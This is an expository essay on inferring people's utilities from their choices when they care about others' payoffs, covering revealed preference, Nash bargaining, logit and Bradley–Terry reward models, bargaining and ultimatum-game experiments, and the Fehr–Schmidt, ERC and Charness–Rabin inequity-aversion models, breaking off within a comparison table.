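# Inferring human utilities from choices when people care about others' payoffs

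## What does a choice reveal about what a person values?

Economists and AI researchers often infer what people value from what they choose. Their usual tool is a utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to the options a person prefers. An economist may fit one to purchases or to bargaining, and an AI company may fit one to the judgements of workers who compare a chatbot's answers. In both cases, someone has to decide what the numbers can depend on, and the simplest option is to count only what the chooser gets. Many people, however, have other-regarding preferences, which depend on what other people get, whether out of altruism, envy, fairness or reciprocity. Someone with such preferences may turn down a share of a sum of money because of who gets the rest.

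### Revealed preference

Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure that quantity accurately, and he advised social scientists to use rankings instead. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed to define preference by choice, without mentioning mental states, an idea known as revealed preference. Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) recounts, but they still use his method to build a ranking from observed choices and to test whether the choices are consistent enough to have one.

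In the simplest version of revealed preference, if a person chooses X from a set that also contains Y, the economist records that X is at least as good as Y for that person. A consistency condition, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, rules out reversals. Someone who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y and leave X when choosing from another set that contains both.

Ordinary good manners can break this rule. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one last apple, but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. Her choices are contradictory if an economist records the options only as "apple" and "nothing". The contradiction disappears if the economist records the lone apple as "the last piece of fruit", which Erna leaves out of politeness. But an economist who may redescribe every option at will can make any set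 of choices consistent, and the theory then rules nothing out.

Economists and philosophers still disagree about what a preference is. Some say it is only a pattern in choices, while others say it is a state of mind that produces a choice only in combination with beliefs about what the options will bring. The second view matters when a person misunderstands the options, because the same preferences with different beliefs would have led to a different choice.

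### The arbitrary zero and unit

A ranking does not show how much better one option is than another. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get that information from choices between risky options, called lotteries. They gave conditions under which a person chooses among lotteries as if to maximise the expected value of a utility function.

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, explain how to measure a person's utility with a lottery. A good outcome, say $10, is given a utility of 1, and a bad one, say $0, a utility of 0. The utility of $2 is then the chance of winning $10 (and otherwise nothing) that the person likes exactly as much as $2 for certain. If that chance is 30%, the utility of $2 is 0.3.

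The economist's choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Starting from 150 and 50 would have given $2 a utility of 80, and the new numbers would describe the same person equally well. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Rescaling preserves ratios of differences, so the step from $0 to $2 is 30% of the step from $0 to $10 on both scales. But it can change comparisons between people, so if $2 has utility 0.3 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben, we can't conclude which of them gets more out of $2.

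The procedure also doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. An economist can apply it to "$2 for me" or to "$2 for me and $8 for a stranger". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows either description, and the procedure may assign them different utilities.

### Rejecting $2 out of $10

Two games show the difference. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. In Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the sum is 100. If the responder accepts an offer of x, the proposer gets 100 − x and the responder gets x; otherwise both get 0. In the dictator game, the first player divides the same sum, but the recipient cannot reject the split, so fear of rejection cannot explain a gift.

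If players cared only about their own money, a responder would accept any positive offer, a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing, and a dictator would keep everything. But responders do reject low offers, as *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) found in the first ultimatum game experiment.

Suppose a proposer offers $2 out of $10 and the responder rejects it. Three different things can go by the name of her utility.

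Her choice utility is the function that best describes her choices, whatever her motives. Taken at face value, her rejection means she ranks "$2 for me, $8 for him" below "nothing for either of us". Her own-payoff utility is the part of choice utility that depends only on what she gets. It is presumably still higher for $2 than for $0, since she would pick up $2 from the pavement. Her well-being is how well her life goes for her, and we can't tell from the rejection alone whether saying no raised or lowered it.

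An observer who records only a person's own money cannot make these distinctions. If she takes $0 when she could have had $2, he must conclude either that she prefers $0 to $2 or that she made a mistake. At least four other explanations are better specified.

A responder who rejects a $2 offer may dislike having less than the proposer. Accepting would give her $2 but leave her $6 behind, while rejecting leaves them equal. If so, she still values the $2 as much as she otherwise would, but she dislikes the $6 gap at least as much. Her rejection doesn't show how much stronger that dislike might be.

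The responder may refuse the $2 because she wants to punish the proposer. She still values the $2, but she is willing to give it up to take $8 away from someone who, as she sees it, treated her badly. If a coin toss had produced the same split, a responder who only wants to punish would accept the money, whereas one who dislikes getting less than the proposer would still refuse it. So if punishment is the motive, her choice utility depends on how the split came about, and no function of the two payoffs alone can represent it.

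She may be following a norm against accepting insulting offers. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen separated this kind of motive from the others in *Rational Fools* (1977). His example, quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), is torture. If knowing that others are tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, because their suffering affects your own welfare. If you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen was writing about concern for others, not resentment of a stranger's $8, but the same distinction applies to the ultimatum game. A responder who is upset by the gap may protect her own well-being by rejecting the offer, while one who rejects it on principle may knowingly leave herself $2 worse off.

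She may instead have made a mistake. Perhaps she thought a second round would follow, as it does in most haggling, and refused in order to get a better offer. In that case, the rejection is evidence about her beliefs, and we need other evidence to infer how much she values $2.

Mistaken choices can be common and understandable. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. The paper imagines a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and his choices don't reveal a difference that he feels. Choice and experience can also diverge, though less severely, in people with normal memories. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors prolonged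 the procedure for half of them by about a minute of mild discomfort. Those patients afterwards rated the whole procedure better, although they had been through more discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues also report experiments in which people generally relied on such memories when choosing which of several episodes to repeat. Experienced utility is narrower than well-being, since a life can go well or badly in ways other than pleasure and pain, but the gap between choice and experience still means that we can't simply infer what is good for people from what they choose.

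Inferring welfare from choice fails when people care about others, even if they make no mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people expect a view of their own welfare to be about themselves, but their preferences also cover other people, social justice and moral ideas, all of which influence their choices. A single ranking therefore cannot closely match both what people choose and what is good for them. Sen writes that a person with no use for such distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

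### The Nash bargaining solution

Much bargaining theory starts from two rational people's utilities and derives the agreement they would reach. John Nash's 1950 model consists of the set of utility pairs the players could reach by agreement and the pair they get if they fail to agree. Nash required the agreement to satisfy four axioms.

- Scale invariance: rescaling a player's utility, with a new zero or a new unit, must not change the agreement chosen.
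- Pareto optimality: no other feasible agreement is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the two players' positions are interchangeable, they get equal utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out but the chosen agreement remains available, the players still choose it.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. This rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' utility gains, each measured from what that player would get if they failed to agree.

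Suppose two people will share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise, and each person's utility equals the dollars they receive. If the first person gets x dollars, the product of their gains is x(10 − x), which is largest at x = 5. Tripling the second person's utility triples the product at every split, so the best split is still $5 each, as scale invariance requires. Changing the shape of a utility function, however, can change the best split. If the first person's utility is the square root of her dollars, so that each further dollar matters less to her, the product becomes √x · (10 − x), which is largest when she gets about $3.33.

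An economist who gets the shape of a player's utility wrong will predict the wrong agreement. Her choices between lotteries over her own money can correct the shape for her attitude to risk, but they cannot reveal a dislike of getting less than the other player, because the lotteries don't include anyone else's payoff. Applications of Nash's theory usually avoid this problem by assuming that each player's utility depends only on that player's own payoff. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining experiments, calls this an auxiliary assumption. None of Nash's four axioms contains it, and his formula works equally well with a utility that depends on both payoffs.

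### Choices with noise in them

People do not choose the same way every time, so researchers who fit utilities to data need a model that allows for slips and wavering. The most common is the logit choice model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with its utility advantage. For two options A and B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U(A) − U(B))))

U is choice utility, and λ (lambda) measures how closely the person's choices follow it. At λ = 0, the person chooses at random. As λ grows large, they choose the option with higher utility nearly every time.

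If U is the responder's own dollars, this model gives accepting the $2 an advantage of 2 over rejecting it. She then accepts 88% of the time with λ = 1 and 73% of the time with λ = 0.5. Noise can therefore explain why a person who cares only about money sometimes rejects the offer. It can't explain why she would reject it most of the time, because with any λ above zero the option with the higher utility is the more likely choice. If a responder rejects $2 in seven cases out of ten, and the model is right, then U is higher for rejecting than for accepting, so it must include something besides her own dollars.

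The choices determine only the product of λ and the utility difference, so doubling λ and halving every utility leaves each probability the same. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The zero and unit of utility are therefore arbitrary, as they are in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

AI researchers know the two-option formula as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), gives the logit formula with λ = 1 and r in place of U.

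Two branches of AI research rely on this kind of inference. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent's behaviour over time, such as a person's driving, and estimates the reward function (the AI researcher's name for a utility function) that would account for it. In reward modelling, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a function that scores an AI system's outputs, to score the chosen answers above the rejected ones. The training penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person made. If the chosen answer scores one point above the other, P is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores one point below, P is 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31. Training shifts the scores to reduce the penalty. Lambert remarks that researchers often treat the two fields as separate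 because their methods differ so much, though the problem is the same at a high level. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, who helped to found inverse reinforcement learning, proposes that machines should pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, with human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. He lists relative preferences, the wish to have more or less than someone else, among the programme's open problems.

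A chooser with utility U gets x, and another person gets y. An observer can leave y out of U without loss if U is the sum of a part that depends on x and a part that depends on y, and both options leave y the same. Choices reflect only differences in U, so the part that depends on y cancels out. The ultimatum game does not meet this condition, because the proposer gets $8 if the offer is accepted and nothing if it is rejected. If the chooser cares about the gap between x and y, her utility does not split into two such parts, so holding y fixed may not be enough.

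## Do bargainers respond to relative payoffs?

Suppose two people divide a pile of poker chips, and an experimenter doubles the cash value of each chip for one of them. If each player's utility is her own money, the doubling changes only the unit of one player's utility, and Nash's scale invariance implies that they should divide the chips as before. If either player also cares about what the other gets, the doubling changes more than the unit, because the same division of the chips now leaves a different gap between their payoffs.

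Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, ran this kind of test on 30 pairs of undergraduates, who bargained face to face. Ten pairs split a dollar, and all chose 50 cents each. Ten more split a dollar under a rule that one of them could take at most 60 cents. They also all chose 50 cents each, as the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. The last ten pairs divided 60 chips, worth 1 cent each to player A and 2 cents each to player B. Nash's solution still gives each player 30 chips, or 30 cents for A and 60 cents for B. All ten pairs instead gave A 40 chips and B 20, so that each earned 40 cents.

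Nydegger and Owen suggested that the players were comparing their gains. An economist who kept Nash's formula and assumed that each player's utility depended only on his own money would need another explanation, and might infer that B's utility was the square root of his money.

All ten agreements were identical, perhaps partly because of the setting. Roth and Malouf point out that people who bargain face to face put considerable social pressure on each other, which may matter more to them than a few cents. Nydegger and Owen also had to assume that utility rises in proportion to money, so a sceptic could still attribute the result to the players' attitudes to risk.

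### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In 1979 Roth and Malouf removed both problems. Their players typed messages at separate computer terminals to opponents they could not identify. They divided lottery tickets instead of money, in a design the experimenters called a binary lottery game.

Each player has her own prize, and each percentage point of the tickets gives her a 1% chance of winning it. She gets nothing if she doesn't win or if the two players fail to agree. If we set the utility of her prize at 1 and of nothing at 0, a share p of the tickets gives her an expected utility of p. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because it would affect only how she valued amounts between nothing and the full prize, and the game has no such amounts.

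Nash's solution predicts that the players will divide the tickets equally whatever the prizes are, because changing a prize only rescales a player's utility. A player with half the tickets has a utility of 0.5 whether she could win $1 or $1,000. The prediction is also the same whether or not the players know each other's prizes, since they can work out each other's utilities from the tickets alone.

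Each participant played four games against different opponents. When both prizes were $1, all 11 pairs who knew both prizes divided the tickets equally. In the most relevant game, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. To equalise expected money, the player with the smaller prize would need 75% of the tickets, 50 points more than the other player. Among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the average gap was 34.6 points in that player's favour. Among the eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize, it was −2.5 points, close to an equal division.

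With a gap of 34.6 points, the player with the smaller prize has an expected gain of about 84 cents and the other player about $1.23, compared with about 63 cents and $1.88 under an equal division of tickets. However, few pairs may have agreed on a division close to the average. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that agreements tended to fall into two groups, one near equal tickets and the other near equal expected money.

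The method assumes that a player's utility depends only on whether she wins her own prize, as Roth and Malouf acknowledge in a note. Suppose instead that the player with the smaller prize loses 0.3 units of utility whenever her opponent wins the larger one. With a share p of the tickets, her expected utility is p − 0.3(1 − p). If her opponent cares only about his own prize, his expected utility is 1 − p. Nash's formula maximizes the product of the two, which gives her about 62% of the tickets even though the formula is still scale invariant. The 1979 results therefore count against the combination of two claims, that bargaining is scale invariant and that each player cares only about her own prize, but they don't establish which is false.

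Roth and Malouf prefer to treat concern for the opponent as part of how people bargain rather than as part of their utilities. They argue that no experiment can refute a theory of bargaining if theorists may revise the players' utilities after seeing the agreement. My figure of 0.3 would face the same objection if I offered it as an explanation, unless a researcher had first measured it in some other choice.

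The equal division of tickets among players who knew only their own prizes fits Nash's theory, but these players may simply have split equally whatever both of them could see. To test this, Roth and Malouf (1982) had players divide chips with a cash value. In some games, a rule visible to both players made each chip for player 2 use up as much of the total as two chips for player 1. If utility is proportional to chips, this rule multiplies player 1's possible gains by 1.5 and player 2's by 0.75 compared with an ordinary game. Under scale invariance, a division of 50 chips each should then become 75 and 37.5, a gap of 37.5 chips. Players who knew only what their own chips were worth agreed on almost equal divisions, with average gaps of between 2 and 7.3 chips, so scale invariance failed here too.

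Information about money nevertheless affected bargaining in a way that information about chips did not. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes an experiment, published by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan in 1981, in which players bargained over lottery tickets for prizes stated in chips. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth, still divided the tickets about equally, although they could have made the same arguments about unequal chips that other players made about unequal dollars. When players also knew the cash values, the one with the less valuable prize got more of the tickets.

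### Who has to know about the gap

In the 1979 experiment, either both players knew both prizes or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied this separately for each player. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, so their expected winnings were equal when the $20 player got 20% of the tickets and the $5 player got 80%. Either both players knew both prizes, neither did, only the $20 player did, or only the $5 player did. For half the pairs, the experimenters also made it common knowledge who had this information, so each player knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on.

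According to Roth, agreements clustered around equal tickets unless the $5 player knew both prizes. When the $5 player did know, a second cluster appeared where that player got 80% of the tickets, which equalized expected winnings. When only the $20 player knew, a $20 player who disliked being ahead could have offered extra tickets, but no second cluster appeared to suggest that many did. The pressure for equal money seems to have come from the $5 player, who may have disliked being behind or may have seen the gap as a good argument for getting more tickets.

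Players who pressed this argument risked ending with no agreement. Pairs failed to agree most often, in 33% of games, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and the $5 player could not tell that the $20 player didn't know. A $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was only $5, and the $5 player could mistake the doubt for a bluff. Among the pairs without common knowledge, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached an agreement, but they agreed less often, so their average payoff was no higher than that of $5 players who knew only their own prize. Roth takes this to suggest that the players were weighing the risks of bargaining sensibly. The result is compatible with both selfish players and players who care about the gap in payoffs.

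### Turning money down

Rejections are easier to interpret than agreements, because a rejection is one person's decision and an agreement needs two people's consent. Some of the most informative rejections come from games in which players take turns making offers and the sum shrinks after each refusal. Suppose a player turns down $4 out of $10, the sum shrinks to $6, and she proposes $3 each. Even if her opponent accepts, she gets a dollar less than she turned down, so if she cared only about her own money, she would have done better to accept the $4.

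Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, concluded from the pattern of rejections and counterproposals that money payoffs did not measure the bargainers' utility. They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments. One such counterproposal could be a slip or a change of mind, but a pattern that recurs across experiments is harder to dismiss. The pattern doesn't show what the players valued besides money, and Ochs and Roth refer only to "nonmonetary components of utility".

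In the ultimatum game, the responder's answer ends the game, so a responder who understands the rules can't be rejecting an offer to get a better one. Croson (1996), in *Information in Ultimatum Games*, found that responders rejected 7% of offers in the ordinary version with $10, and cites rates of 8.3% and 4.17% from two comparable experiments. These rates are low, but proposers in her experiment offered $4.50 on average, so few responders had to choose between a small sum and nothing. When Croson asked responders afterwards for the lowest offer they would have accepted, their average answer was $2.11.

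Croson also varied whether responders knew that the proposer was dividing $10 and whether offers were stated in dollars or percentages. Responders who saw a percentage without knowing the total couldn't tell how much money they were being offered.

| Form of the offer | Does the responder know the total? | Average offer | Offers rejected | Lowest acceptable offer, as stated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
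| Dollars | Yes | $4.50 | 7% | $2.11 |
| Dollars | No | $3.57 | 4% | $1.68 |
| Percentage | Yes | $4.20 | 21% | $3.23 |
| Percentage | No | $3.92 | 3% | $1.50 |

*Percentages converted to dollars out of $10. Each row covers between 26 and 29 offers.*

When offers were in dollars, proposers offered 93 cents less on average to responders who did not know the total. So part of their usual generosity was probably caution, since a responder who can't see the proposer's share can't object to it. Straub and Murnighan's experiment, which Croson reviews, gives more direct evidence about responders, who were much more willing to accept very low offers when they did not know the total. But knowing the total also lets a responder judge whether the proposer is being mean, so these comparisons can't separate a dislike of unequal payoffs from a wish to punish the proposer.

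In the two rows where responders knew the total was $10, those who saw percentages could work out that 30% was $3, yet they said they would insist on about a dollar more than those who saw dollar amounts. They also rejected more offers, six against two, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. No fixed function of the two payoffs can explain why responders would treat identical payoffs differently. Croson suggests that percentages draw attention to relative shares and so lead people to give them more weight.

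### What people give up for equality

In Nydegger and Owen's chip game, the players could equalise their money without wasting any chips. Roth and Malouf report a game in which equality meant wasting tickets. One player could have up to 60% of the tickets and the other up to 30%, and neither player's share reduced the other's. Of 19 pairs, 17 took the full 60% and 30%, and only one cut the larger share to 30% for equality. But these players knew only their own prizes, so they could not compare how much money they stood to win.

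Players were more willing to waste money when they could compare their payoffs. In *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, Herreiner and Puppe (2009) asked pairs to divide four indivisible goods. Each possible bundle was worth a known amount of money to each player, and the amounts could differ between the two. In one problem, a pair could have 45 units of experimental money each, or 46 for one player and 75 for the other. Of the 43 pairs who reached an agreement, 22 chose 45 each.

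At the experiment's exchange rate, choosing the equal division over the unequal one cost the player who would have been behind about 4 cents and the other player €1.25. Even a mild dislike of being behind could make the first player refuse the unequal division. The second may have preferred equality too, or may have settled for it because the first would not agree to anything else.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, found much less willingness to waste money. Their 112 participants bargained over short menus of possible payoffs and strongly tended to avoid inefficient equal divisions. In one menu, the players could either get 40 points each or give one player 40 and the other 120. The player who would get 40 either way could have insisted on equality without losing any points. Participants faced 22 menus in changing roles, so they may have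 accepted being behind in one round because they expected to be ahead in another. The researchers doubt that a general rule of this kind explains their results, because the rate of equal agreements varied systematically from menu to menu.

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested scale invariance more broadly, with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs they sold to the experimenters for a euro cent or a yen each. When every hen laid one egg for either player, about 90% of pairs took 75 hens each. When one player's hens laid two eggs, scale invariance still required 75 hens each, but the most common agreement gave that player 50 hens and the other 100, so each had 100 eggs to sell.

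Some players even accepted less than they would have earned by walking away. In one treatment, the player with the more productive hens would earn 180 if the pair failed to agree, and the other player would earn 30. Some possible agreements paid both players more than this, but the most common agreement was again 100 each. In just over half of all agreements in this treatment, one player got less than she would have without a deal. Either player could quit at any time, so the player who could have had 180 was giving up as much as 44% of a guaranteed payoff, though in Paris this was only 80 cents.

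Players would give up only a limited amount. Equal divisions were rare in treatments where they would have cost one player 62% or more of the guaranteed payoff. Most agreements that left someone below that payoff began with the less favoured player proposing equality and refusing anything less. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, too, the outcome depended on what the player with less to win knew. But there, failure to agree left both players with nothing, so a player who could win $20 had a selfish reason to give way.

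### Are equal splits only conventions?

Two selfish people may agree on an equal split because it is the obvious choice. Each prefers some agreement to none and expects the other to accept half but not much less. Game theorists call such an agreement a focal point. If an equal split is only a focal point, we can infer something about the players' expectations from it, but not whether they care what the other gets.

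Roth and Schoumaker tested this idea with a two-stage game between a player with a $40 prize and one with a $10 prize. Each player first states what share of the lottery tickets they want. If the demands add up to more than 100%, each player then either repeats their demand or accepts the other's offer. Suppose the $40 player asks for 50% and the $10 player for 80%. The $40 player can accept 20%, or repeat her demand for 50% and risk getting nothing. If she cares only about her own prize, she should accept 20% whenever she thinks he is more than 60% likely to repeat his demand. Her expectations about his choice can therefore be enough on their own to lead her to an agreement that equalises expected money.

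The experimenters tried to create such expectations. Participants played 25 games, and two of the three groups unknowingly played the first 15 against a computer. The program pushed towards a division of 20% for the $40 player and 80% for the $10 player in one of these groups, and towards 50% each in the other. The third group, a control, played only against people. In the last ten games, everyone played against members of their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in earlier games.

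The $40 players' average share in those last agreements was 27.3% in the group trained on 20–80, 49.7% in the group trained on 50–50, and 43.2% in the control group. The differences did not change significantly over the ten games. Since the prizes and rules were the same for everyone, expectations must account for much of the difference. But the experimenters trained people only on divisions that earlier bargainers had favoured. They did not show that people could learn to keep to an arbitrary division, such as 35–65, or explain why equal tickets and equal money had stood out in the first place.

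Bargainers can also equalise ranks when they do not know the payoffs. In another part of Herreiner and Puppe's experiment, players saw only how each of them ranked the bundles of goods, and they had read in the instructions that the ranks might be a poor guide to the money. Even so, in 80% of 209 agreements, players chose a division with the smallest difference in rank among the efficient ones. Equal ranks made up 83% of agreements when they were efficient, but only 3% when they were inefficient. The players may have treated rank as a rough guide to money, or they may have needed some standard and used the only one they had.

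The appeal of an equal split can depend on options that nobody chooses. Galeotti and colleagues compared menus containing an equal division and one unequal division with menus that added a third option, the unequal division with the two players' payoffs swapped. In most cases, more pairs chose equality from the longer menu, where it was a compromise between one player's favourite and the other's. A dislike of unequal payoffs alone does not predict this, because the two original divisions pay the same in both menus.

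Expectations therefore partly explain what happens when two people have to agree, but they explain much less about choices that one person can make alone. A responder who understands the ultimatum game knows what she will get if she accepts, so a belief about what the proposer expects gives a selfish responder no reason to refuse. Navarro and Veszteg's favoured players also didn't need their opponents' consent to collect 180. If they understood the game and still accepted 100, their choice utility included something besides their own money, whether a dislike of being ahead, an attachment to equal division or a reluctance to disappoint the other player. The pairs who divided 60 chips into 40 and 20 may have had such motives too, but two selfish players could have made the same agreement if each expected the other to insist on equal money.

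## How do inequity-averse models separate a person's own payoff from the comparison with others?

Ochs and Roth concluded that bargainers' utility had "nonmonetary components" but did not say what they were. In *A Comparative Model of Bargaining*, Bolton (1991) proposed that people bargain as if over both absolute money, which is the cash a player gets, and relative money, which is the disparity between the players' cash. A player who turns down $4 out of $10 and then proposes $3 each out of $6 gives up a dollar of absolute money for a better relative position.

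If people give up some of their own money to do better relative to others, they should do so less when it costs them more. Zwick and Chen tested this in *What Price Fairness?* (1998) with students who took turns proposing how to divide 50 Hong Kong dollars. Every refusal cost both players a fixed fee, which was higher for one of them. The higher that player's fee, the less willing they were to hold out for a fair division. Someone who refused unfair offers purely on principle would have ignored the fee.

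### Fehr and Schmidt's model

The best-known model of this kind comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players, a person's utility is

U = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0)

In a two-player inequity-averse model, a player's utility is her own money minus a penalty for inequality. The penalty is α times the difference in payoffs if she is behind, and β times the difference if she is ahead. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a player who gets $2 while the other gets $8 has a utility of 2 − 0.5·6 = −1. If they swap payoffs, her utility is 8 − 0.25·6 = 6.5.

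Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. They cite an experiment by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman in which people ranked possible payoffs for themselves and another person. Participants strongly disliked having less than the other person, and many also disliked having more, though less strongly.

Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. Someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to be a dollar less far ahead, which they find implausible. Someone with a β below 0 would enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but leave them out because such people would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games they study. That is a good reason for predicting how a group will behave, but not for inferring what one person values.

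There is no upper limit on α. Suppose a player who is behind can pay $1 to destroy d dollars of the other player's money. She loses the dollar and the gap shrinks by d − 1, so her utility changes by −1 + α(d − 1). She gains if d is more than (1 + α)/α. With α = 0.5, she will pay $1 to destroy any amount over $3. With α = 4, she will do so for any amount over $1.25.

In a group of n people, she compares herself with each of the others, and the model averages the penalties:

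U = own − (α/(n − 1))·Σ max(other − own, 0) − (β/(n − 1))·Σ max(own − other, 0)

Each sum runs over the n − 1 other people. Gaps between those people do not enter her utility.

### The smallest acceptable offer

Take an ultimatum game over a sum of 1, and suppose the proposer offers a share s below one half. Accepting gives the responder s but leaves her behind by 1 − 2s, while rejecting gives her a utility of 0. She accepts when

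s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, she insists on at least 25% of the sum, and with α = 1, at least a third. With α = 4 the minimum is 44%, and it stays below half however large α is. She accepts any share above one half because, with β below 1, the penalty for being ahead is always smaller than the money she receives.

We can also use the rule to infer α from a responder's choices. If the smallest share she would accept is s, her α is s/(1 − 2s). If she rejects $2 out of $10 but accepts $3, her α is between about 0.33 and 0.75. Near an equal split, small differences in behaviour correspond to large differences in α. A minimum acceptable share of 40% implies an α of 2, while 45% implies 4.5.

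A proposer's offer is harder to interpret, because it also depends on what the proposer expects the responder to accept. Fehr and Schmidt illustrate this with an imaginary population in which 30% of responders have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. A proposer who cares only about his own money does best to offer a third of the sum, which an observer might mistake for generosity. Nine in ten responders accept that offer, so his expected payoff is 0.9 × 2/3, or 60% of the sum. If he offered a quarter, only six in ten would accept, and his expected payoff would fall to 45%.

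### All or half

In a dictator game, each dollar the dictator gives away costs her $1 and reduces her lead by $2, so her utility changes by −1 + 2β per dollar until the two players have equal amounts. If β is below 0.5, she keeps everything. If it is above 0.5, she gives exactly half, because giving more would put her behind. At exactly 0.5, she is indifferent between all gifts from zero to half.

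Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that people in a dictator game will give either nothing or half, but many give an amount in between. They cite one experiment in which about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 60% gave something less than half and 20% gave half. In another, about 40% gave nothing, 20% gave something less than half and 40% gave half. Fehr and Schmidt accept that these results refute the model's prediction.

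They suggest letting each extra dollar of lead hurt more than the one before. A dictator might then hand over the first few dollars, when her lead is large, and keep the rest. Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, offer a model that allows this. In it, people care about their own money and about their relative standing, which the model measures by their share of the total. A simple function of this kind is

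U = own − k·(share − 1/n)²

Here k is how much the person cares about her standing, and 1/n is an equal share among n people. Suppose a dictator with k = 25 divides $10 with one other person. If she keeps $8, her utility is 8 − 25·(0.8 − 0.5)² = 5.75. Keeping $7 gives her 6, and keeping $6 gives her 5.75 again, so she gives away $3. As a responder, she would reject an offer of $2, because its utility is 2 − 25·(0.2 − 0.5)² = −0.25. Rejecting gives her 0, because the model treats a total of zero as equally shared.

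But this model does not easily explain why some people give exactly half. The penalty is nearly flat close to an equal split, so a dictator can always gain by keeping a little more than half. Fehr and Schmidt's penalty has a sharp corner at equality, so it can produce exact equal splits. A penalty with both a corner and a curve can produce every kind of gift, but it adds another parameter to estimate.

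A dictator may also give an in-between amount because further dollars are worth less and less to her, even if her dislike of being ahead is linear. Suppose β = 0.25, so giving away a dollar reduces the penalty by 0.5. If each of her first seven dollars adds more than 0.5 to her own-payoff utility and each later one adds less, she keeps $7. We can't tell from one choice about $10 whether her own-payoff utility or her dislike of being ahead is curved.

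### When inequity-averse people look selfish

Some choices do not reveal whether a person is inequity-averse. *Direct Tests* describes a dictator game in which each player starts with $10, and the other player gains $3 for each dollar the dictator gives up. Any gift would cost the dictator money and put her behind, so Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that, whatever her α and β, she gives nothing, just as a selfish dictator would.

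Competition can have the same effect. Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir ran a game in four countries in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting essentially the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts this for any values of α and β. A proposer who loses gets nothing and can't prevent inequality. By bidding slightly more than the others, he can win what is left of the money and finish ahead of the other proposers. Someone who saw only this game would have no reason to suspect that any of the proposers cared about equality.

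### A choice among three people

The models differ more sharply in larger groups. In ERC, a person compares herself with the group's average and does not care how the others divide the rest. In Charness and Rabin's model of 2002, she wants the total to be large and the worst-off person to do well. We can write a simple version as

U = (1 − w)·own + w·[d·lowest payoff + (1 − d)·total payoff]

where w is the weight she gives to the group and d is how much of that weight goes to the worst-off.

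Suppose she must choose one of three divisions that each give her $10. The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 for Fehr and Schmidt, k = 25 for ERC, and w = d = 0.5 for Charness and Rabin.

| Division | Chooser | Second person | Third person | Fehr–Schmidt utility | ERC utility | Charness–Rabin utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $8 | $8 | 9.50 | 9.93 | 13.50 |
| B | $10 | $20 | $0 | 6.25 | 10.00 | 12.50 |
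| C | $10 | $20 | $10 | 7.50 | 9.83 | 17.50 |

*Compare the utilities within a column only, since each model has its own scale.*

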